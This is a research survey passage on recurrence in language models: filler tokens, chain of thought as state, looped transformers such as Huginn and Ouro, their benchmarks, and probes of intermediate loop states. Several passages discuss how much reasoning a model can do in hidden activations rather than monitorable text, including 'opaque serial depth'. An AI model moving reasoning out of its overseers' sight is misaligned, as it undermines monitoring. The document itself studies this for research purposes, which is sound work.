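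*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examined the activations of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they processed filler. The facts needed for each question appeared early, and the models combined them in late layers. When the stored data at the filler tokens was replaced with data from another question, the model gave that question's answer, so it was using what it had computed there. The researchers could also read intermediate values from the activations with 82% to 94% accuracy without knowing the right answers. Greenblatt had found no reliable gain from filler for DeepSeek V3 on arithmetic, but the later study used tasks that divide cleanly into parts, where filler should help most.

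### Text as a recurrent state

Written reasoning supplies all four things that recurrence can. Each new token adds another pass through the layers, and every pass applies the same weights to text that includes the model's own earlier output. The text keeps intermediate results, and the model can write more for a harder problem. A Sokoban agent that walks in a circle to gain time gets something similar, since each extra move gives it three more ticks of computation.

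In one sense, the text is also a complete record of the model's state, because the model computes everything in its key-value cache from the tokens. If someone deleted the cache, the model could rebuild it from the text and continue as before, apart from rounding errors. The current board is not enough to rebuild the Sokoban agent's activations, because they also depend on earlier boards.

In earlier research on chain of thought, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the benefit of writing depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length *n*. Some of their proofs assume a small change in how transformers rescale their activations.

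| Written tokens | Problems a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Includes every problem that needs only a fixed number of internal states, however long the input |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of tokens adds so little because a circuit can check every possible text at once. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens and the model writes log₂ 1,024 = 10 tokens, each a 0 or a 1. It could write only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 texts. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether each token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it. Exactly one text passes, and it contains the answer. The circuit needs little more depth than a single forward pass. With 1,024 written tokens, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ possible texts, far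 too many to check.

If a model can write a number of tokens proportional to the input length, it can update a small state after every part of the input. For example, a model that tracks five objects while instructions rearrange them can write the new arrangement after each instruction. Each step then only requires combining the last arrangement with the next instruction. Five objects have only 120 possible arrangements, so one token could stand for each, and 1,000 instructions would take 1,000 tokens.

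With a polynomial number of tokens, the model can run any polynomial-time program. For each step of the program, it writes a record of what changed. To read a memory location, it uses attention to find the most recent record that mentions that location. General Sokoban probably remains out of reach, as it does for recurrent networks.

As with the constructions for a single pass, training may not find the weights these proofs describe. The proofs still support an argument many safety researchers rely on, that if a task needs a long serial computation, an ordinary transformer has to write some of it out as text, where people can monitor it. The argument is weaker for tasks a model can do mostly in parallel, and it does not guarantee that people will understand the text.

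### How writing differs from the Sokoban agent's state

Both systems are recurrent, but they pass on very different states. The Sokoban agent has 96 channels with a number for each of 100 squares, so at least 9,600 numbers return to its layers at the next tick. It can extend several paths at once and gradually weaken one of them. A language model has to commit to one token at a time. It can't erase a mistaken token the way the agent erases a dead end, so it can only write a correction after it.

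Writing a token also prevents small errors in the activations from building up from one pass to the next, unless they are large enough to change which token is written. A written "86" is still the same token a thousand steps later, whereas the agent's signals fade on large boards.

Recurrent networks and models that write out their steps also learn differently. Training usually adjusts a recurrent network by calculating how a small change in its state would have affected later results. Sheffield and colleagues point out that ordinary training cannot do this through a written token, because a token can only be swapped for another, not changed slightly. Developers can instead train a model to imitate good text or reward it for text that leads to right answers.

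Moreover, a language model is first trained to predict text, much of it written by people, including worked solutions in which the writer tries something, notices that it fails and goes back. The Sokoban agent was given no such examples and developed its procedure from rewards alone. A language model that writes out two routes, compares them and selects one is searching by any reasonable definition. But it could have learned this from human examples, so it is weak evidence that training tends to produce search by itself, which is what Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know. Later training with rewards can take the written procedure beyond what people do, and may also make the text harder to follow.

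### Thoughts fed back as vectors

Coconut, a design that researchers at Meta proposed in 2024, lies between a model that writes and a recurrent network. The model feeds its final activations back into the first layer as the next input, instead of choosing a token. It can do this many times before it returns to words. Training can adjust these "continuous thoughts" directly, as in a recurrent network, because no choice of token interrupts the calculation. Unlike the Sokoban agent, which overwrites its state, the model keeps all its earlier thoughts available to attention.

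In the example with four layers and three tokens, a Coconut model that replaced the written tokens with vectors would have the same chain of 12 layers, but all 12 would be hidden. Other designs fall between words and vectors. Sheffield and colleagues treat anything as hidden unless it began as human-readable material in training and still serves as the same kind of data. The table applies their rule to a four-layer model that makes ten passes.

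| What the model feeds back after each pass | Layers in the longest hidden chain |
|---|---|
| An ordinary token | 4 |
| A token from a new vocabulary without human meanings | 40 |
| A weighted mixture of several tokens | 40 |
| Its final activations, as in Coconut | 40 |

The rule depends on how developers build and train a model, not on whether anyone can follow its text. Ordinary tokens count as readable even if training with rewards has turned the reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this rule so that developers can calculate the depth before training, and they recommend measuring separately how well people can monitor the text.

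Conversely, vectors may be readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines many tokens together over repeated steps and passes activations as well as text from one step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's opaque serial depth at no more than 608,016 if nobody can interpret what passes between the steps, which is 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding ordinary model. If people can interpret it, the limit falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's figure.

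## What are looped language models, and what does looping gain?

A looped language model applies one block of layers several times before it outputs each token. Looping greatly improves accuracy over running the same layers once, especially in mathematics. A looped model stores less knowledge and predicts text slightly worse than an ordinary model of the same effective depth, but it matches or beats the ordinary model on some reasoning tasks. So far, looped language models have not matched the maze networks, which solve much larger problems by running many times longer than in training.

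### From Universal Transformers to language models

The Universal Transformer of 2018 shared one set of weights across its whole depth and could stop earlier on some inputs than on others, according to the history in *Looped World Models* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026). ALBERT, a language model from 2020, also shared weights between layers, mainly to save memory. Lu and colleagues also cite a theoretical paper from 2023, *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, which proved that a looped transformer can run arbitrary programs without more weights for longer ones.

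Developers of large language models paid little attention to looped models, mainly because looped models predicted text worse than ordinary models with the same effective depth (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*). Interest returned in 2025, after written reasoning had shown that models can do better if they compute for longer before answering. A loop lets a model do some of that computation without writing it out.

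### Opening layers, a repeated core and closing layers

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights. It has only eight layers, in three groups.

1. Two opening layers, the "prelude", turn the text into activations *e*.
2. Four core layers form the block that repeats. They start from a state of random numbers, *s*₀. At each loop, a small adapter combines the current state with *e*, and the four layers compute the next state, *s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁).
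3. Two closing layers, the "coda", turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

The prelude's output enters the core again at every loop. Geiping and colleagues took this idea from "recall" in Bansal and colleagues' maze networks. With *r* loops, the effective depth is 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers.

The researchers drew a new loop count at random for each training step, so the core could not rely on stopping at a particular loop. The counts averaged 32, with most below that and a few far above it. To save memory, they adjusted the weights using only the last eight loops of each run.

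Huginn was trained on 795 billion tokens, after two failed attempts. In the first, the activations became nearly identical across tokens. In the second, the core learned not to use the state it received from the previous loop, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one.

The table shows how the finished model's scores changed with the number of loops. All three tests are multiple choice, and guessing scores 25%. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions and is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and MMLU covers exam questions from many subjects.

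| Loops | Effective depth | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 24.1% | 29.3% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 20 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 36 | 32.5% | 45.1% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68 | 34.4% | 48.7% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 132 | 38.2% | 65.2% | 31.4% |

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems where the model writes out its steps, accuracy rose from 0% with one loop to 42% with 32 loops.

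The looped model's scores at one loop overstate the benefit of looping, because the model rarely ran only one loop during training. Geiping and colleagues therefore trained a second model with the same layers that always ran its core once. After 180 billion training tokens, the one-loop model solved 2.2% of the GSM8K problems and the looped model solved 10.2%. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, the scores were closer, at 73.2% and 80.6%.

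The twin has the same number of weights as Huginn but far fewer serial steps, and it needed far less computation. Training Huginn took nearly as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. The comparison shows that extra computation helped, but a developer could have used the same amount to train a model with more layers instead.

### Extra depth or shared weights?

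Saunshi and colleagues separated the effects of extra depth and weight sharing by comparing each looped model with two ordinary ones. The first had the same layers but ran them only once, so any advantage of the looped model over it must come from extra depth. The second had as many separate layers as the looped model ran in total, counting repeats, so any difference between the two must come from sharing weights.

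Simple tasks that need serial steps but few weights can be solved almost as well by looping one layer as by stacking separate layers. When the task was to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing any intermediate sums, a single layer never got the answer right. One layer looped 12 times was right in 99.6% of cases, and 12 separate layers in 100%. When the task was to follow 32 references through a string of letters, one layer scored 49.0%, one layer looped six times scored 99.5%, and six separate layers scored 99.6%.

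The researchers then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. The largest had 24 separate layers and about a billion weights. Every looped model had an effective depth of 24. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Closed-book questions test remembered facts, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer.

| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book questions | Open-book questions | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives |
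|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, run once | 7.40 | 11.2% | 33.9% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.9% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 7.90 | 9.3% | 30.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8% | 13.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| 4 layers, looped six times | 8.79 | 6.7% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

Saunshi and colleagues compare the gain from looping with the gain from adding separate layers. On closed-book questions, going from four to 24 separate layers adds 9.4 percentage points, and looping the four layers adds 4.9, or 52% as much. Looping gains 77% as much as the extra layers on math word problems and 133% as much on reasoning primitives. It thus substitutes for separate layers better in reasoning than in remembering facts.

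The "reasoning primitives" are very short tasks. In one, the model reads *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = *a*, *d* = *b* and has to give the value of *d*. That takes two lookups, and 24 layers should be more than enough for them, so the ordinary model's lower score probably reflects what it learned in training rather than a shortage of serial steps.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Saunshi and colleagues trained the ordinary 24-layer model with an extra objective that pushed each block of four layers to have weights similar to the next block's. The model kept its separate weights and never looped. Its perplexity hardly changed, but its score on math word problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, and its score on the primitives rose from 47.5% to 57.2%. An unlooped transformer can therefore gain the same advantage if its layers do similar work. With a weaker push towards similarity, however,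 the score on the primitives was 42.5%, lower than without the extra objective.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a larger advantage from shared weights on an arithmetic task. Small models had to evaluate nested expressions of up to 24 operations in a single forward pass, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. All the models in the table had an effective depth of 12 and the same amount of training.

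| Model | Up to 10 operations | Up to 24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 separate layers | 93.6% | 34.8% |
| 6 layers, looped twice | 93.4% | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, looped four times | 97.9% | 92.2% |
| 2 layers, looped six times | 98.1% | 78.0% |

The same arithmetic rules apply at every level of an expression, so a short looped block needs to learn them only once. With more training, the separate layers might have matched it. Saunshi and colleagues' addition task also applies one rule many times, but separate layers solved it perfectly, so sharing weights does not always make a difference.

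### Facts and their use

Looping does not let a model store more facts. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to memorize invented biographies, each with a name, gender, birth date, university, major and employer. They calculated how much information each model had stored based on how confidently it predicted these details. The models stored about two bits per weight whether they ran once or looped four times.

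A looped model has fewer weights than an unlooped model of the same effective depth, so it has less room for facts, which explains the closed-book results. Keeping some layers out of the loop seems to help. When Saunshi and colleagues looped only the middle layers of a 12-layer model, it scored 11.0% on closed-book questions, close to the 11.2% of the model with 24 separate layers.

Scores on factual tests can still rise with the number of loops, as Huginn's did on MMLU. Extra loops give the model more chances to use what it has stored. A question may require combining several facts, and a model that learned to answer after many loops may not have retrieved the fact it needs after only one loop.

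Geiping and colleagues tested the distinction by giving Huginn a relevant fact before each question of a science test. Its score rose from 38.2% to 49.2%, nearly level with OLMo-7B, an ordinary model with twice as many weights. They conclude that Huginn has memorized fewer facts but can reason about the facts it is given. This is weak evidence, because the ordinary model Pythia-12B gained more from the same help, rising from 35.4% to 48.0%.

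### Ouro and its larger rivals

Zhu and colleagues also trained the Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as were used to train Huginn. Ouro loops its entire stack of layers. The version with 1.4 billion weights has 24 layers, the one with 2.6 billion has 48, and both run them four times. The researchers began with eight loops but reduced them to four because training became unstable.

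The table compares them with ordinary models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. BBH is a collection of varied reasoning tasks, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and MATH500 contains competition problems.

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.6% | 51.4% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| BBH | 71.0% | 71.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
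| GSM8K | 78.9% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| MATH500 | 82.4% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% |

Ouro matches ordinary models that have about three times as many weights, but it doesn't save computation. Running the smaller Ouro's 1.4 billion weights four times takes about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 5 billion weights, and the larger Ouro takes about as much as one with 10 billion.

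The models also learned from different data. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, while Ouro's later training stages concentrated on mathematics, code and worked answers. That focus probably explains part of Ouro's large lead on MATH500. When both kinds of model wrote out long reasoning, Ouro's lead disappeared on some tests. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger Ouro model solved 50.3% of the problems and Qwen3 8B solved 66.7%.

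Ouro can also stop early. After each loop, a small "exit gate" estimates the probability that the model should stop there. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the probability of having stopped by then is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. That exceeds a user-set threshold of 0.5, so the model stops after two loops. With ordinary training, such a gate tends to make the model run the maximum number of loops every time, so Zhu and colleagues rewarded it for spreading the stopping probability across different numbers of loops. They then trained it separately to continue only when another loop would noticeably improve the prediction. The smaller Ouro scored 66% on MMLU with an average of 2.5 loops and 67.4% with four.

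Huginn can stop looping when two successive loops give almost the same prediction, without a gate or special training. With this rule, it took an average of 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, so the number of loops is not a simple measure of how much reasoning a question needs.

### Converting an ordinary model

Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) used less by converting TinyLlama, an ordinary pretrained model with 22 layers. They removed six layers and arranged the rest as four opening layers, a core of eight, and four closing layers. Each transformer layer adds its result to the activations it receives, so all the layers work with a similar format and the core could take its own output as input.

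The converted model first trained on 26 billion tokens of ordinary text to recover from the conversion, then on another 26 billion tokens, a large share of them mathematics. The average number of loops rose gradually to four. The original TinyLlama trained on the same text.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TinyLlama | 45.2% | 12.8% | 44.4% | 36.5% |
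| Converted, 1 loop | 26.5% | 9.7% | 36.2% | 31.6% |
| Converted, 32 loops | 51.2% | 14.2% | 44.8% | 37.7% |

The converted model beat the original in mathematics with 73% of its weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. McLeish and colleagues also trained models on mathematics alone and compared them at the same amount of training compute. The looped versions were again more accurate, as were looped versions of two other models, OLMo and Llama. Starting from existing weights also saved a lot of training. They estimate that a model starting from random weights would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up with a converted Llama.

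### What one more loop is worth

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) measured how much performance models lose by sharing weights. The study trained 116 small models, all with an effective depth of 20. Each looped model had two opening layers, two closing layers, and a core that supplied the other 16 steps by running eight layers twice, four layers four times, or two layers eight times. Models of the same width therefore needed almost the same computation per token.

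Their formula estimates how many weights an ordinary model would need to predict text equally well after training on the same number of tokens:

*N*(effective) = *N*(used once) + *r*^φ × *N*(looped)

Here *r* is the number of loops. If φ were 1, looping a layer four times would be as good as having four separate layers, while at 0 the repeats would add nothing. The best fit was φ = 0.46. The table applies this fit to the three designs and leaves out a small adapter that feeds the input back in.

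| Loops | Layers stored | Layers run | Equivalent separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 6 | 20 | 9.2 |

A model with 410 million weights, looped four times, predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. Looping may be worthwhile when memory is the main constraint, but it is a poor choice for anyone short of compute.

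The exponent φ depends on the model's design and training method. It fell to 0.38 when Schwethelm and colleagues adjusted the weights using only the second half of the loops, a shortcut similar to the one used for Huginn. It rose to 0.65 when they gave the model a second parallel channel for passing activations between loops. They did not add that channel to the ordinary models, which might also have benefited.

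These figures are for text prediction, and Saunshi and colleagues also found looped models worse at it. The two groups disagree about reasoning. On math word problems and reasoning primitives, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models of equal effective depth. They trained their models on much less text than Saunshi and colleagues did, which may have been too little for an advantage to appear, and they consider the question unresolved.

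*Parcae* (2026) introduces a looped design that limits how strongly the state can grow from one loop to the next. Its models match ordinary models that have up to twice as many weights. Its scaling laws suggest that developers should increase the number of loops and the amount of text together as the training budget grows. Extra loops after training help less and less, because each one captures a fixed share of the gain that remains. If that share were half, three loops would capture seven eighths of the possible gain.

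Looping also slows generation because each loop has to wait for the one before, so the delay per token grows with the number of loops (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). The key-value cache grows too if every loop keeps its own copy, but this growth is largely avoidable. Ouro could keep only the last loop's cache while generating its answer, with almost no loss of accuracy on GSM8K (78.9% in both cases). Keeping only the first loop's cache reduced accuracy to 18.7%.

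### Are looped models deeper than ordinary ones?

Researchers have tried looping both to save weights at an ordinary depth and to make models deeper than ordinary ones.

| Model | Layers stored | Loops | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues' looped models | 6 to 12 | 2 to 8 | 20 |
| TinyLlama, ordinary | 22 | 1 | 22 |
| Saunshi and colleagues' looped models in the main comparison | 4 to 12 | 2 to 6 | 24 |
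| Qwen3-32B, ordinary | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Huginn | 8 | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Converted TinyLlama | 16 | 32 | 264 |

In the controlled comparisons, looped models take no more serial steps than an ordinary small model. Ouro, Huginn and the converted TinyLlama take more. Geiping and colleagues say that Huginn, at 132 layers, is deeper than even the largest fixed-depth transformers. The larger Ouro model is three times as deep as Qwen3-32B with less than a tenth of the weights, and all of its steps are hidden.

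The models don't always benefit from that depth. On ARC-Challenge questions without worked examples, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops, an effective depth of 36 to 52 layers. With 25 to 50 examples in the prompt, it kept improving up to about 32 loops, so it can use more depth when there is more to process. The larger Ouro model gained 22 percentage points on MMLU between its first and third loops but only one more from the fourth.

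Writing tokens still adds far more serial steps than looping does. When Qwen3-32B writes 100 tokens, the last one can depend on a chain of 6,400 layers. Ouro can also write tokens, and each one adds 96 or 192 layers.

### Running for more loops than in training

The maze networks of Bansal and colleagues trained with at most 30 iterations and solved very large mazes when run for 2,000, about 67 times as many. But Ouro's performance starts to fall almost as soon as it exceeds the four loops it trained with. The table shows results for the larger version of Ouro. The first row is for the base model, and the other two are for a version that writes out its reasoning, tested on olympiad and AIME problems.

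| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.6% | 67.6% | 73.6% | 74.6% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 19.0% | 68.6% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.2% | 57.6% | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.0% | 52.0% | 70.3% | 64.7% | 57.0% | 56.3% | 49.7% | 39.0% |

The decline is much steeper when the model writes out its reasoning. Small errors in each forward pass may add up over a long text, although Zhu and colleagues do not test this. The smaller Ouro holds up better, scoring 66.8% on OlympiadBench after eight loops. Even beyond the training range, Ouro gave fewer harmful answers to dangerous requests as the number of loops increased.

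In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) ran Ouro for up to 32 loops on small logic circuits with yes-or-no answers. The larger model's accuracy peaked at 64.2% with four loops and fell slowly to 58.3% with 32; guessing would score 50%. So the model does not break down on short answers, but loops beyond four do not help it.

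Models trained with varying numbers of loops can still work when run with more loops than their training average. The converted TinyLlama trained with an average of four loops and works well at 32, but comparing its results at one loop and 32 doesn't show that the loops beyond the fourth helped. Huginn, which trained with an average of 32 loops, scored 42% on GSM8K with 32 loops and 47.2% with 64. But for the 64-loop test, Geiping and colleagues also averaged the weights from several points in training, which may explain the improvement.

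In these tests, Ouro received more loops on the same questions, which may not have required any further steps. The maze networks, by contrast, received larger mazes along with more iterations, and a larger maze needs more rounds of the same local operation. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, provides a closer parallel to the maze experiments. He converted a Qwen model with half a billion weights and trained it on problems with a known number of steps, at first with the correct intermediate result after each loop. The model learned to carry out one step per loop. It could then solve problems about 1.5 times as long as those in training, with 70% accuracy at 18 steps. The maze networks extrapolated much further, from mazes 9 squares wide to mazes 201 wide.

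Differences in design may account for some of this. Bansal and colleagues' networks needed recall to extrapolate at all, and they were trained to improve whatever partial solution they received. Huginn has recall, but Ouro does not. Few language tasks are as uniform as a maze, where one simple rule works at any size. Running more loops to solve problems harder than those in training is one of the unsolved problems that McLeish and colleagues list.

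Looping may also help extrapolation less than some comparisons suggest. For example, two models can both have an effective depth of 12 in training, one with two layers looped six times and the other with six layers looped twice. If both then run for 12 loops, the first runs twice as many loops as it did in training, and the second runs six times as many. Viakhirev and colleagues found that such comparisons favour the model trained with more loops. When they compared small models at the same multiple of their training loop counts, the advantage of looping disappeared on the circuit task and shrank on a pointer-following task.

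### Looping in leading models

The vast majority of current language models run their layers only once, according to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026). The main known exception among leading models is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, part of which is reportedly a looped transformer.

It is not publicly known how many layers Astra repeats or how many times it repeats them. If Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is right, looping has at most doubled the number of hidden serial steps since that model, and much of looping's benefit could come from reusing weights. Companies rarely publish the architectures of their best models, so outsiders cannot tell how many other models contain a loop.

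## What happens inside a looped language model from one loop to the next?

Small looped transformers trained on a single task can follow a chain of steps loop by loop, and researchers can change the answer by changing the state partway through. By contrast, looped language models trained on ordinary text improve their answers over the first several loops but show little sign of separate intermediate steps. Nobody appears to have edited a partial answer inside one of these language models to see whether the output changes to match.

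The table checks looped models for four signs of planning that researchers found in the Sokoban agent.

| Sign | Sokoban agent | Small looped transformers that follow a chain | Looped language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read a plan or partial result | Yes | Yes, in most training runs | Provisional answers, but hardly any intermediate steps |
| Changing it changes behaviour | Yes | Yes | Apparently untested |
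| It improves with each repetition | Yes | Yes, by about one step per loop if there are enough loops | Yes, but it soon levels off |
| Extra repetitions solve more problems | Yes, about 5% more levels | Yes, chains up to about 1.5 times as long as in training | Mostly up to the number of loops used in training |

A model that follows a chain can show all four signs without searching, because it never has to choose between alternatives.

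### Looking for intermediate results in Huginn

Researchers can stop a looped model after any loop and check what it would have answered. The simplest method, the logit lens, converts the activations directly into token probabilities, using the same final step that produces the model's output. Huginn has two layers after its loop, and the "coda lens" runs the activations through these layers before converting them.

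Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, used both lenses to look for a hidden chain of thought in Huginn. They gave it 2,000 problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to write only the answer. Huginn solved 19% of them. They then selected 67 solved problems in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. If a model works out 2 × 3 + 1 in two steps, 6 should become a likely token in an early loop and 7 in a later one.

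Lu and colleagues didn't find this pattern over 16 loops. Both results became more likely within the first few loops, and the final result generally ranked higher than the intermediate one. In most examples the two results switched order around the sixth loop. This could mean the model was revising its answer, but they left that question open.

The output of both lenses also depended on the layer. After the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits. The logit lens produced digits after the first layer, where the coda lens produced words such as "answer". A lens can therefore fail to show information that the activations contain. The problems may also have been too small for this test, because one loop of Huginn has four layers and might complete both operations before the first reading.

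Huginn's scores give a second reason to doubt that it reasons in long hidden chains. When it had to answer GSM8K math problems immediately, it solved 3.1% with four loops and 4.9% with 32, and did no better with 256. When it could write out its steps, it solved 25% to 38%, depending on how strict the answer-format check was.

### One step per loop

Intermediate steps are easier to find if researchers know what they should be. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, used a ring of 16 numbered points. The prompt lists the links between them in random order, then gives a starting point and a number of hops. In one example, the links lead from 3 to 11, 6, 2 and 9, so the answer after four hops is 9. During training, the models predicted the text of such prompts, including the answers, but never saw the intermediate points of a walk written out.

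The researchers compared a block of four layers looped eight times with an ordinary transformer of 32 separate layers, which has eight times as many weights. They trained each model from five random starting points. At the first learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training) they tried, the looped model learned the task in all five runs and the ordinary model in none. At a lower rate, the ordinary model succeeded in four of five. The ordinary model can therefore represent a solution, but training finds one less reliably.

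Learning also depended on how a fixed depth was split between layers and loops. At an effective depth of 32, a 16-layer block looped twice never learned the task, but blocks of two, four and eight layers learned it in at least four of five runs.

Sesodia and colleagues then trained probes to read each point of an eight-hop walk from the activations just before the answer. The points became readable in order, at a pace that depended on how many loops the model had.

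| Layers in the block | Loops | How the model completed eight hops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one hop per loop, finishing by loop 12 |
| 4 | 8 | About one hop per loop, though the first took two loops and two later hops shared one |
| 8 | 4 | Several hops per loop, with the answer in the last |

The model with 16 loops followed this pattern in two of the three runs examined. In the third, it reached the right answer, but hops two to seven never became readable.

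The looped models mostly followed the links forward in order from the starting point, whereas the doubling method would cover eight hops in three rounds. The model with 16 loops even took 12 hops forward when four hops backward around the ring would have reached the same place.

In the ordinary 32-layer model, the probes could read almost nothing before layer 25, and then all the points of a four-hop walk became readable within a few layers. The model may have done the earlier work at other token positions, which the probes did not cover. When the researchers also trained layers 8, 16 and 24 to predict the next token, the successful runs developed gradual steps like the looped model's. Looping therefore makes a readable step-by-step procedure more likely, but an ordinary transformer can learn one too.

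These experiments may help explain the negative result for Huginn. The logit lens followed every hop in only one run for each number of loops, while probes on shorter walks could read every hop in most runs. Lu and colleagues trained no probes. Huginn also learned from general text, in which few predictions have a known series of intermediate answers.

### Changing the state partway through

To test whether the looped model uses these intermediate points, Sesodia and colleagues gave it two prompts with the same ring but different starting points. After a given loop, they replaced the model's state for the first prompt with its state for the second, then let the remaining loops finish. On six-hop walks, in two runs, the model always gave the second prompt's answer if they replaced the state after the second loop or later. In a third run, it always did so if they replaced the state after the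 sixth loop or later.

The result confirms that the answer depends on the copied state, but that state might contain more than the current point. A stricter test copies the state from a walk on one ring into a walk on a different ring. Suppose the copied state represents point 6, reached after two hops on the second ring. If the model needs only the current point to continue, it should look up where 6 leads on the first ring. It did this in only one of five runs, and the version with 16 loops never did. In most runs, then, the state probably also carries information about the links ahead.

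In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) studied chains of facts that a model has to recall from its weights. In their example, "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", the model has to recall John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. They trained small models on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combined two of them. They kept 5% of the facts out of all the combined questions, so the models learned those facts only individually.

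A four-layer transformer that ran once could not combine the reserved facts, and neither could an ordinary eight-layer one, however long it trained. The same four layers learned to combine them when looped twice. The model with four loops memorized its training questions within roughly 100 passes through the data, then learned to answer new combinations of the other facts, and could combine the reserved ones only after thousands of passes.

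The activations explain the difference. In the ordinary model, the connecting entity (Lennon in the example) became readable only around layer seven of eight, which left too few layers to recall the second fact. Training also did not push the model to store the reserved facts a second time in its late layers. The looped model has the same facts available in every loop.

Kohli and colleagues tested this causally by corrupting the first half of a question, then restoring the original activations at one layer to see whether the right answer returned. In the looped model, restoring any layer of the first loop affected the answer, as expected if later loops use the connecting entity.

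Researchers have not yet reported a similar test for a large looped language model. Viakhirev and colleagues made a cruder change to the larger Ouro model, which normally rescales its state after every loop. When they removed the rescaling between loops but kept it before the output, accuracy at four loops on logic circuits dropped from 64.2% to zero, and a probe could no longer read the answer. The change disrupted the whole state rather than one partial answer, so we can learn little from it about what Ouro computes in each loop.

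### States that settle into a cycle

If a loop refines a draft answer, the changes should shrink as the draft gets better. Blayney and colleagues looked for this in Huginn, Ouro 1.4B, a converted version of Meta's Llama, and Parcae. They measured how far each layer's output was from its value after 128 loops. The distance quickly fell close to zero in every model except Ouro, whose state kept drifting.

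A settled model still changes its activations within each loop, because each layer's output settles at its own fixed point. Suppose a block has two layers, where the first halves a number and adds 3, and the second subtracts 1. Starting from 0, the first layer outputs 3, 4 and 4.5 over the first three loops and approaches 5, while the second outputs 2, 3 and 3.5 and approaches 4.

| Loop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | After many loops |
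|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5 |
| Second layer | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 |

Eventually, the number goes from 4 to 5 and back to 4 in every loop. The real models follow a similar cycle with thousands of numbers per token. Unlike the maze network DT-Net, Huginn very rarely alternates between different states from one loop to the next. Such behaviour affected about 0.02% of tokens in the main setting and 0.14% when a long description of the assistant's personality came before the question.

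Blayney and colleagues also compared the stages of processing within each loop. In ordinary language models, some layers mainly gather information from many tokens, and later ones turn the result into a prediction of the next token. They measured the gathering by scoring how evenly each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. Ouro's pattern within a single loop resembled that of a whole Llama model, and it repeated in the next loop. Parcae's loops resembled an ordinary model of the same design. The converted Llama kept the early and late stages outside its loop and repeated the middle ones. Huginn's stages didn't match those of any ordinary model the researchers knew of.

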